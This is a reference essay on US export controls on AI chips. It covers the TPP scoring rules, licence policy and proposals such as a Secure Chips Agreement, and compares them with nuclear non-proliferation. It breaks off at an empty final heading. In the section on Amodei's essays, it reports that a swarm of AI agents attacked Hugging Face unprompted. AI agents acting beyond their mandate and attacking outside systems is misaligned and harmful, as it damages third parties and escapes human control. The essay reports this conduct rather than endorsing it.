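# Chip export controls and the restraint of frontier AI

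## What the chip export controls restrict and how they work

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has changed the restrictions several times. It tightened them in October 2023 and extended them to more countries. In January 2026 it made some sales to China possible, and in November 2026 it added limits on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

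BIS justifies the controls on national security grounds, above all the modernisation of China's military. The controls also matter to people whose main worry is advanced AI itself, because compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, depends on physical goods that a government can withhold. Few other means of influencing AI development work that way. Some writers see the controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime, and others see them as a way to protect an American lead that developers could use to proceed more cautiously. Critics argue that the controls intensify the race between the United States and China and make agreement harder. A fourth group would sell China chips of limited power and keep Chinese developers on American technology.

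### The chips and who makes them

Developers create frontier models, the most capable of their time, through very large training runs. During training, computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. Most of that work is matrix multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for video games, suit this work because they do many multiplications in parallel.

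A hundred chips are far too few for a large training run. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need some 29,000 of them, wired together closely enough to work as one machine.

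Better chips have not removed the need for more of them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. It also cites estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every six to ten months. If both trends hold, a developer who wants to stay at the frontier needs 1.6 to 3.6 times as many chips every 1.43 years for a run of the same length.

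Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that AI developers use but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips on processes tailored to Nvidia's designs. Each finished chip sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Printing the finest circuit patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply most of the other critical tools, and American firms dominate chip design software. A country that wants to make its own equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip has to replace all of these suppliers or find ways to do without them.

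*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy. A cluster of thousands of chips draws enough power to be noticeable, its owner can keep others from using it, and officials can measure how much computing it does. Because there are so few suppliers, a government that influences one of them influences the whole market. Proponents concede that some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, need little compute, that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and that tight controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build a rival industry. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues also disagree among themselves about which uses of this leverage would be desirable.

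### Pledges, codes and hard restraint

Most international efforts to make AI safer depend on consent. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies agreed with the Biden administration on voluntary safeguards, including security testing. The G7 countries released a code of conduct for developers that autumn as part of the Hiroshima Process. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 nations including China agreed to commission a report on the state of the science.

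None of this stops anyone, and *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) found little follow-through on earlier agreements. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but well over a year later fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice. The rest faced no penalty. The G20's principles are weak because they are vague. Every member supports fairness in AI, yet the European Union was moving to ban kinds of facial recognition that China permits in the name of social stability.

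Chip controls are a hard restraint, meaning one that withholds something physically needed, whether or not the restrained party agrees. A company can break a code the day after signing it, but it cannot carry out the run described above without 29,000 H100s or their equivalent. The drawback is that a government can impose a hard restraint without negotiating, so neither it nor the target has promised anything in return.

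The two kinds of measure might fit together in what international relations scholars call a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no single body in charge. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of climate change, where treaties, a scientific panel, funds, development banks and coalitions of cities each handle a part. The paper predicts something similar for AI because different bodies can take on different problems, a small group can act where a universal one would stall, and rules can develop without a treaty. But because no one coordinates the institutions, gaps and duplication build up, and a state that dislikes one institution can set up another to undercut it. The paper names the United States and China as the kind of rivals among whom this happens.

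Roberts and colleagues think a regime complex for AI already exists, but that it is weak and its parts mostly work in isolation. They include summits, principles and standards bodies in their survey of governance, but treat the chip controls as a barrier to it, one of the policies by which states pursue advantage. This placement is a judgement that defenders of the controls reject. They disagree about whether to count a hard restraint as part of the regime complex or as something that fragments it.

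### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of the two main rules on 7 October 2022, and the official text appeared six days later as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule created a category of controlled chip, number 3A090 on the US control list, and a matching category, 4A090, for computers that contain such chips. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China. They also needed one for a much wider range of goods if they knew the goods would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

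A limit on chip sales alone would have pushed China towards making its own, so BIS also tried to restrict its chipmaking. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the stated aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy and to manufacture certain high-end chips. BIS put some chipmaking machines on the control list. It also required licences for other goods bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips of three types: processors with features of about 16 nanometres or less, dense flash memory and advanced working memory (DRAM). The controls apply to people too, so an American engineer needs a licence to service a machine in one of those factories, even if the machine falls outside US jurisdiction.

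The limits on equipment took effect on the day of release, and the limits on American staff took effect five days later. Companies complained about the haste. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

The weak point of the 2022 rule was its definition of a controlled chip. The rule covered a chip only if it had both high processing power and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for moving data in and out. The speed threshold made sense in theory, because chips in a large cluster constantly exchange results, but it also gave Nvidia a simple way to comply. Del Sozzo and colleagues recount that Nvidia launched the A800 and H800, which were essentially its controlled A100 and H100 with slower connections, and sold them legally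 in China.

The October 2023 rule removed the test of data speed, so that processing power alone could bring a chip under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. It had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China, so it extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A companion rule issued the same day revised the controls on chipmaking equipment.

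Later rules added to this framework. In 2024 BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory as a separate product. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

### Scoring a chip

Since October 2023 the controls have turned on one number, total processing performance (TPP). BIS introduced it after companies pointed out that the 2022 wording allowed several ways of doing the sum. The definition is short:

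TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this step as two operations, and manufacturers' datasheets normally list twice the MacTOPS figure. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that gain. BIS illustrates the threshold of 4,800 with a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (600 × 8 = 4,800). A chip that does 300 trillion per second at 16 bits gets the same score.

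The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia designed for export under the 2023 rule, performs 296 trillion, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under half the threshold. If both chips ran at the same share of their peak speed, a developer would need 6.7 H20s to replace each H100, or close to 200,000 H20s for the 100-day run described earlier.

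If a chip handles several bit lengths, exporters must calculate its TPP using the one that gives the highest score. They count only "dense" operations. Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high for sparse data, in which half the numbers are zero and the chip skips them. Using the sparse rate for the H100 gives a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct value.

The figures also agree with an independent calculation. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's strongest chip of 2025, the B300, with the best chips China could buy under different rules. They found a gap of 23.6 times when the best available chip was the H20, and 3.54 times when it was the H200. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. Dividing the first gap by the second gives 6.67, and the two scores above give 6.69.

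If the controls used only a TPP threshold, a company could avoid them by splitting a big chip into smaller ones and selling more of them. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip falls in the top tier of control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres is below the 4,800 threshold, but BIS still controls it because its density is 10. A designer can get under the density limit by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but this makes each chip more expensive. Padding the package with cheap silicon from an old process does not lower the density, because the formula counts only the area of logic circuits with modern, non-planar transistors.

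A second, lower tier covers data-centre chips that a well-funded buyer could still assemble into a large training system. It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside both ranges. The chip uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, which gives it a density of 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is 0.3 below the 3.2 threshold. These controls therefore did not cover the H20, but Washington separately imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025.

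TPP is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it measures only arithmetic performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the thresholds ignore the size and speed of a chip's memory, which matter a great deal in AI work. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ widely in how useful they are for AI.

### How a licence decision runs

An exporter with chips to sell works through four matters in turn.

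The exporter first computes the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density and compares them with the thresholds in category 3A090. A server that contains a controlled chip falls under 4A090, and several other categories of electronics have a sub-paragraph for products that reach the same performance. A consumer chip, meaning one that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. Above that, the exporter can usually ship it to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days to see whether it objects. The same notification procedure covers data-centre chips in the lower tier.

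Whether an advanced chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. US rules sort countries into lettered groups, and a licence is required for countries in D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (US arms embargo), unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. China is in D:5, and Macau is listed separately but treated the same way. In November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, in which chips reach a buyer or country not authorised to receive them.

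Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on who will use the chips and for what. A data-centre company in Germany can buy H100s without a licence, but if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, the seller needs one even though the chips never leave Germany. Some uses, such as in a Chinese supercomputer, trigger a licence requirement by themselves. These tests depend on what the exporter knows, and BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before shipping.

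If an export requires a licence, the outcome depends on the review policy, which is the stance officials take towards an application. The October 2023 rule set two policies for advanced chips. Applications for China and the rest of group D:5 faced a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to grant. Applications for other countries on the list faced a presumption of approval, except where the buyer belonged to a company from China or another D:5 country.

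A third policy now sits between them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips to case-by-case review for China, on certain conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the ceiling as a TPP of 21,000, and the H100 falls below it. The change applies only to exports from the United States, where an independent laboratory must first test the chips. Shipments of the same chips to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

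### Chips that never touch American soil

Most of the restricted chips are made in Taiwan, and many go from there to assembly plants and customers without passing through the United States. Ordinary export law would not cover those chips, but the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

The version for advanced chips has two conditions, and both must apply. First, the chip must meet the performance limits above, and must either be the direct product of certain American technology or software or come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory outside China uses American tools, so the origin requirement is nearly always met. Second, the chip must be going to a covered destination or be intended for a covered company. The October 2022 rule covered China, and BIS extended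 it in 2023 to the longer list of countries and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022) records that BIS also changed its Entity List, the register of foreign organisations under special restrictions, to apply a rule of this kind to some of them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the version for advanced chips now covers destinations worldwide.

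The rule covers two kinds of transaction. In one, Nvidia has its own design made in Taiwan and sells it to a Chinese customer. In the other, a Chinese company designs a chip and orders it from TSMC. No American firm takes part in the second deal, but TSMC still needs a US licence to deliver the chip if it is powerful enough. A factory may find it hard to tell whether a chip is controlled, since the customer knows more about its purpose. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips. The presumption does not apply if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the factory can rebut it by one of a few set routes, which the November 2026 rule narrowed.

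The controls work abroad because American tools are hard to replace and foreign companies don't want to lose access to them. This gives the US government some control over a factory in Taiwan without a treaty. It cannot control every machine in the supply chain this way, and the Netherlands and Japan have since adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Five questions for judging a control

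A government can call almost any measure against a rival "restraint", so this reference uses two separate terms. A system of restraint is a set of rules and practices that together limit dangerous AI development, including development by those who run the system. A race instrument is a measure whose aim or effect is to improve one side's position relative to a rival. One control can be partly both, so a yes-or-no verdict would obscure important differences. The five questions below for assessing controls were written for this reference and do not appear in any law or treaty.

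1. Does the measure limit what can be built? A control might keep a dangerous kind of model from existing for some years, or it might only settle which country builds it.
2. Does it bind those who impose it? Arms control treaties usually limit the arsenals of the countries that write them. An export control restricts what a country's companies may sell, which is a real cost to them, but that is a different thing from limiting what its laboratories may train.
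3. Does access depend on conduct? A buyer might earn chips by testing its models, securing them against theft and admitting inspectors, and lose them by recklessness. If nationality decides the matter, a careful developer on the wrong list has nothing to gain by its care.
4. Do other states accept it? The foreign direct product rule can secure obedience without agreement. Agreement tends to last longer, and it brings the help of foreign customs officers and regulators, whom Washington cannot command.
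5. Does it leave room for cooperative institutions? The United States and China would both have to take part in any serious limit on frontier AI. A control that still lets them share information and negotiate can sit within a regime complex, whereas one that convinces Beijing that talks are a cover for containment makes every other part of the complex harder to build.

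## The case that the controls are the start of a non-proliferation regime

On the most hopeful reading, chip controls give the summits and codes the enforcement they lack. Requiring AI developers to report and test their largest training runs places some burden on them, and a government has less reason to impose it if developers elsewhere escape the same rules. Unlike a code, a chip embargo can constrain a country that chooses to host those developers.

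Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sees the October 2022 controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime for the most advanced AI chips (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means keeping weapons from spreading to more states while leaving the peaceful uses of the technology open to them. The chip controls are incomplete by that standard because they deny chips to some countries but place almost no safety requirements on AI development in the others. Belfield thinks the exporting countries could fill the gap with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which they would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that meet safety standards, as verified by inspection.

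### What the Secure Chips Agreement would require

The plan starts with regulation inside each country. A developer would notify its government before any training run above a compute threshold (Belfield uses 10²⁶ operations). In time it might have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. It would also have to guard its models against theft. Auditors would check the largest data centres for undeclared runs, and regulators could hold back a model that failed independent tests. A company that refused to comply would lose permission to accumulate the chips.

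An International AI Agency would then align the national systems. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which writes nuclear safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. The new agency would grow out of the summits and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, and promises made at summits would gradually become standards. Its monitoring could begin with checking that companies publish the safety policies they promised, and inspections of data centres would come last.

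The penalty would come from the Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would promise not to export advanced chips in large quantities to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could buy again. Belfield proposes to reach this point in four phases: a registry of who holds each chip, audits along the supply chain, security features in the chips themselves, and the ban on sales to states outside the agency. Exporters have reason to take the first three steps anyway to stop smuggling, so a government can begin before deciding whether it wants the fourth.

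Belfield expects the threat to work because chips age quickly. A state can stockpile this year's best chips, but within a few years it will need new ones to compete at the frontier. Enforcement would take only a handful of governments, since few countries host the key suppliers. It also would not affect most of the chip trade. With Sastry, Heim and other co-authors, Belfield has estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 chips sold.

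This would be a large improvement on the present controls on two of the five questions set out earlier. Access would depend on conduct, and the agreement would bind the countries that run it, because members could not use their own chips for training runs that were too risky under the rules. No existing export control does that. But the plan depends on the exporters' own regulation, which has weakened in the United States since Belfield wrote in September 2024. American developers then had to report large training runs under the 2023 executive order, which President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

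The idea has survived that setback. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar pairing, in which member states follow common rules for safe AI development and jointly restrict what reaches non-members. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would apply a presumption of denial to chip sales to non-members. The draft cites the current chip controls as a precedent.

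### Chips and uranium

Belfield's model for the agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Article III forbids its parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the records and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts material to a bomb. The treaty is also a bargain in which, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, states without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised in return to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology.

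This system took a long time to build, which Belfield finds encouraging. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. By 2024 the agency had 178 member states. An AI agency that began with little more than paperwork would be following the same path.

The comparison holds best on the supply side. Enriching uranium and training a frontier model both require scarce equipment running for a long time in a large plant that is hard to hide. The chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) that nuclear exporters watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. Belfield agrees with critics of an "IAEA for AI" that a finished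 model is intangible software, but argues that the process of creating it is not, since by 2030 it might need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips like the H100.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because the finished model matters too. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and seal it in a container, but a thief can copy an entire model without its owner noticing. Developers also publish some models for anyone to download, and a country with too few chips to train such a model may have enough to run it.

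Chips and most of the things people make with them are civilian goods. An inspector can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched it is. There is no equivalent measurement for a training run, because a model that writes software for paying customers may also be good at breaking into computer networks. The Carnegie Endowment observes that nuclear energy has a clearer link to a catastrophic weapon than AI has, and that the private companies leading AI development have little commercial reason to slow down. An AI agency would have to judge commercial products, and a state that failed its tests would lose a source of ordinary economic growth.

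Another difference is that physics sets a rough minimum for the fissile material in a bomb, whereas the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide mechanism for halting large training runs, but accept that these improvements would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete. They suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The limits would then have to keep tightening just to hold the same abilities out of reach, and they would apply to more and more ordinary users.

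Belfield's plan rests on the narrower assumption that the most capable models of each period will keep needing the most compute. This could remain true even as last year's abilities come to need little compute. If so, a chip agreement could limit who can work at the frontier and delay the spread of each new ability without preventing it. Belfield adds that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers reach the frontier without huge clusters.

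There is also no treaty that limits frontier AI and no international agency that inspects it. Critics doubt that governments agree enough about the danger to create such an agency, as they did for nuclear technology in 1957. Belfield expects official testing of new models to supply evidence of the danger, but concedes that scientists know much less about the risks of future models than of present ones. Ansari points out that the export controls depend on officials being able to verify who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do it. The tools that a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready, and by the time they are ready, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to impose them.

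### Two exporters' clubs

An arrangement among sellers of nuclear technology, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, once became a regime that buyers and rivals accepted. The Cold War embargo run by the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) never gained that acceptance.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it and heavy water from the United States. The next year, seven exporting countries started meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that Kissinger, then US secretary of state, and his advisers wanted the Soviet Union in the group from the outset. France was more reluctant to join. It had refused to sign the NPT, and its diplomats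 feared the group would look like a "cartel" of nuclear haves. Kissinger persuaded them by promising that the group would decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone.

The group settled for weak rules because France and West Germany would not agree to full-scope safeguards, which would have required buyers to open all their nuclear activities to inspection, not only the imported ones. It published its guidelines in 1978, partly to calm talk in developing countries of a secret cartel, and then stopped meeting for more than a decade.

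After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme using dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover. The discovery revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 extended its controls to such goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. The NPT's parties endorsed that condition three years later. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete until these changes. It now has 48 member governments. In its summary *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, describes the guidelines as the global standard, which many non-members also follow. Belfield therefore has a real precedent, although the group took nearly twenty years to adopt these changes and did so only after the discovery in Iraq.

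CoCom was older and had a different purpose. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and a related body did the same for China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" whose members met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods. Members applied the lists unevenly. During the détente of the 1970s they asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and firms in Japan and Norway later sold the Soviet Union milling machines that it used to make quieter submarine propellers.

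ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that CoCom worked, despite the complaints at the time. Lind and Mastanduno accept that it probably slowed the Soviet military, but think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology slowed it more. CoCom remained the tool of one bloc, and its members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had a wider membership that included Russia and named no target, but its obligations were much weaker, leaving each member free to decide what to export.

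The nuclear group included the rival superpower and still had rules that mattered, largely because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have the bomb. CoCom existed to keep the Soviet Union behind, so Moscow had no reason to join.

The conditions of sale also differed. Since 1992 a state without nuclear weapons has been able to qualify for nuclear goods by accepting inspections, and members of the group must give the same assurances as anyone else when they import. The group's account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000), claims that suppliers have refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Suppliers have an interest in describing themselves this way, and the group later granted India an exception even though it had nuclear weapons. Even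 so, the ordinary rule was public and a state could choose to meet it, whereas CoCom had no equivalent rule. American officials sometimes wanted to loosen or tighten exports in response to Soviet behaviour, but the other members objected to using the committee for political bargaining.

By these tests the chip controls look more like CoCom. China is the other leading developer of frontier AI and has no part in setting the rules. Licensing still depends mainly on nationality, so a Chinese laboratory does not get access to better chips by testing its models more thoroughly. The controls are also less coordinated than CoCom's, whose decisions applied to all members at once. Washington now bargains with one government at a time, and Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese firms used the delays to stockpile equipment. Some supporters of joint controls openly want to use them for strategic purposes.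 *COCOM's daughter?*, by Wolf and Weinstein, calls for a new allied regime that would go beyond traditional non-proliferation aims.

Belfield's claim is about what the controls could become, so none of this refutes it. But the history suggests that the order of events matters. In the nuclear case, the inspectorate came first, then the treaty, then the exporters' group, which could base its conditions on rules that most states had already accepted. With chips, the embargo came first, and the governments that hold this leverage would have to decide later to use it to support a safety regime that also binds them. So far, nothing obliges them to do so.

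### Evasion, hierarchy and China

One of the three drawbacks Belfield admits is that any such regime encourages evasion, whether through smuggling, more efficient training methods or domestic chip production. Belfield replies that the existing controls already create these incentives, that most assessments found diversion to be small, and that China was years if not decades from making everything itself. Small-scale diversion also matters less for chips than for nuclear material, because a few kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb, while a frontier training run needs far more than a few hundred chips.

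However, this reply depends heavily on when it was written. A year after Belfield wrote, Lind and Mastanduno cited press reports that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, so the claim that diversion is minor and the estimate of China's progress both need checking against later evidence. The agreement could also make diversion worse if it cut off more countries for failing inspections, since more buyers would then have a motive to cheat.

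A second drawback is the divide between haves and have-nots. Critics have long attacked the NPT for letting some states keep a dangerous capability that it denies to others, and Belfield expects the same complaint about chips from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The plan's best answer is that any state that met the AI agency's standards could buy chips, whereas the NPT recognises five nuclear powers and has no procedure for adding a sixth. The agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI.

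This is a good answer on paper, but the nuclear experience shows that it may do little to persuade importing countries. VCDNP notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group still has a poor image in the Global South, where some governments believe that it keeps peaceful nuclear technology from developing countries. Belfield's plan would strengthen this complaint, because it also proposes a joint frontier AI project, led by the United States and open to its allies, which might eventually have first claim on the best chips or even buy all of them. Other countries would then get the previous generation, however carefully they regulated their developers. The Carnegie Endowment also warns that strict Western conditions on AI could drive states towards China, whereas they accepted strict conditions on nuclear technology because they had no alternative supplier.

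The last drawback is tension with China. Belfield answers that the agreement would be less hostile than the status quo, because the current controls cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That contrast has weakened since January 2026, when BIS began reviewing sales of the H200 to China case by case, without asking China to accept international inspection of its AI developers. Chips that China can already buy on those terms can no longer serve as a reward in a future agreement.

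The plan also has an internal difficulty. China could gain access only by satisfying the agency, yet Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of the general hostility between the two countries, Western fears of espionage and China's objections to the chip controls. Belfield also writes that the agreement would "continue and deepen" a situation in which China cannot compete at the frontier. A way back in is hard to reconcile with that, unless the agency were willing to inspect and certify a country that had no say in its standards.

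Belfield suggests that the allied project could become a site for monitoring of the kind used in arms control, with China receiving advance notice of large training runs and edited results of safety tests. This might make the arrangement tolerable to China, which would know more about what its rivals were building but would still not have the chips to build the same.

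## The case that a protected lead buys time for caution

Belfield hopes that the exporting countries will turn an embargo into a regime that China could eventually join. Other supporters of the controls do not expect this, and accept that the controls are a tool for competing in the AI race. They argue that the controls still make AI safer, because a developer with a long lead has time to test its models, fix them and delay their release without the risk of being overtaken that it would face if its nearest rival were only a few weeks behind.

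The best-known advocate of this view is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. He has a commercial interest, since controls on China also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. His essays are still the best place to study the argument, because the argument changed a good deal between January 2025 and November 2026.

### What Amodei wants the lead for

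In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones in some respects at lower cost, and many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips, because developers spend whatever they save on a more capable model. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become lasting.

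In that essay, Amodei treated the lead as an end in itself. He wanted to keep democracies ahead and prevent China from gaining military dominance, and he did not suggest that American developers use the lead to slow down. His colleague Tarun Chhabra said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Anthropic did not want American hardware in Chinese data centres, whether it helped China reach the frontier or compete with American companies.

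A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei now argued that the lead could allow a modest slowdown. He still thought it hopeless to stop AI or slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. But if democracies withheld chips and chipmaking machines, they could delay the autocracies by a few years and use that time to build powerful AI more carefully, while still finishing comfortably ahead. They would need common legal rules to deal with the race among their own companies.

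By September 2026 Amodei was calling outright for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) could now greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

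Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

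*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026) argues that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also thinks that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where AI chips are.

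Amodei proposes different tools for American developers. They would have to assess risks, submit to testing and wait before using a new model to build the next one. A government agency could also block a training run. In September he had also considered capping the compute that companies use for research on new capabilities, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*. He now prefers limits based on what a model can do and how well its developer has secured it.

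In this plan, the chip controls are supposed to keep China far enough behind that the American industry could slow down and still be ahead. The controls would not themselves slow the American industry, and they do not depend on a slowdown. Amodei supported them before he wanted any slowdown, and nothing in his proposals would lift them if Congress declined to impose one.

### How much caution a lead can pay for

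Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers the possibility that American AI will be one to two years more advanced than China's, and recommends preserving the compute advantage for as long as possible. The safety laws it discusses seem unlikely to use up much of a lead that size. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which might take a large company some staff time but cause hardly any delay.

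Amodei wants a much longer slowdown. The extra year or two he wants for alignment work would use up a one- to two-year lead if only American developers slowed down. Tighter controls might lengthen the lead; otherwise, China would have to slow down as well. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a complete pause only if it were verifiable and included China.

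*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one. On that view, the lead is most useful for bargaining, and Washington would have to be willing to give some of it up rather than protect it indefinitely.

### Keeping chips from terrorists

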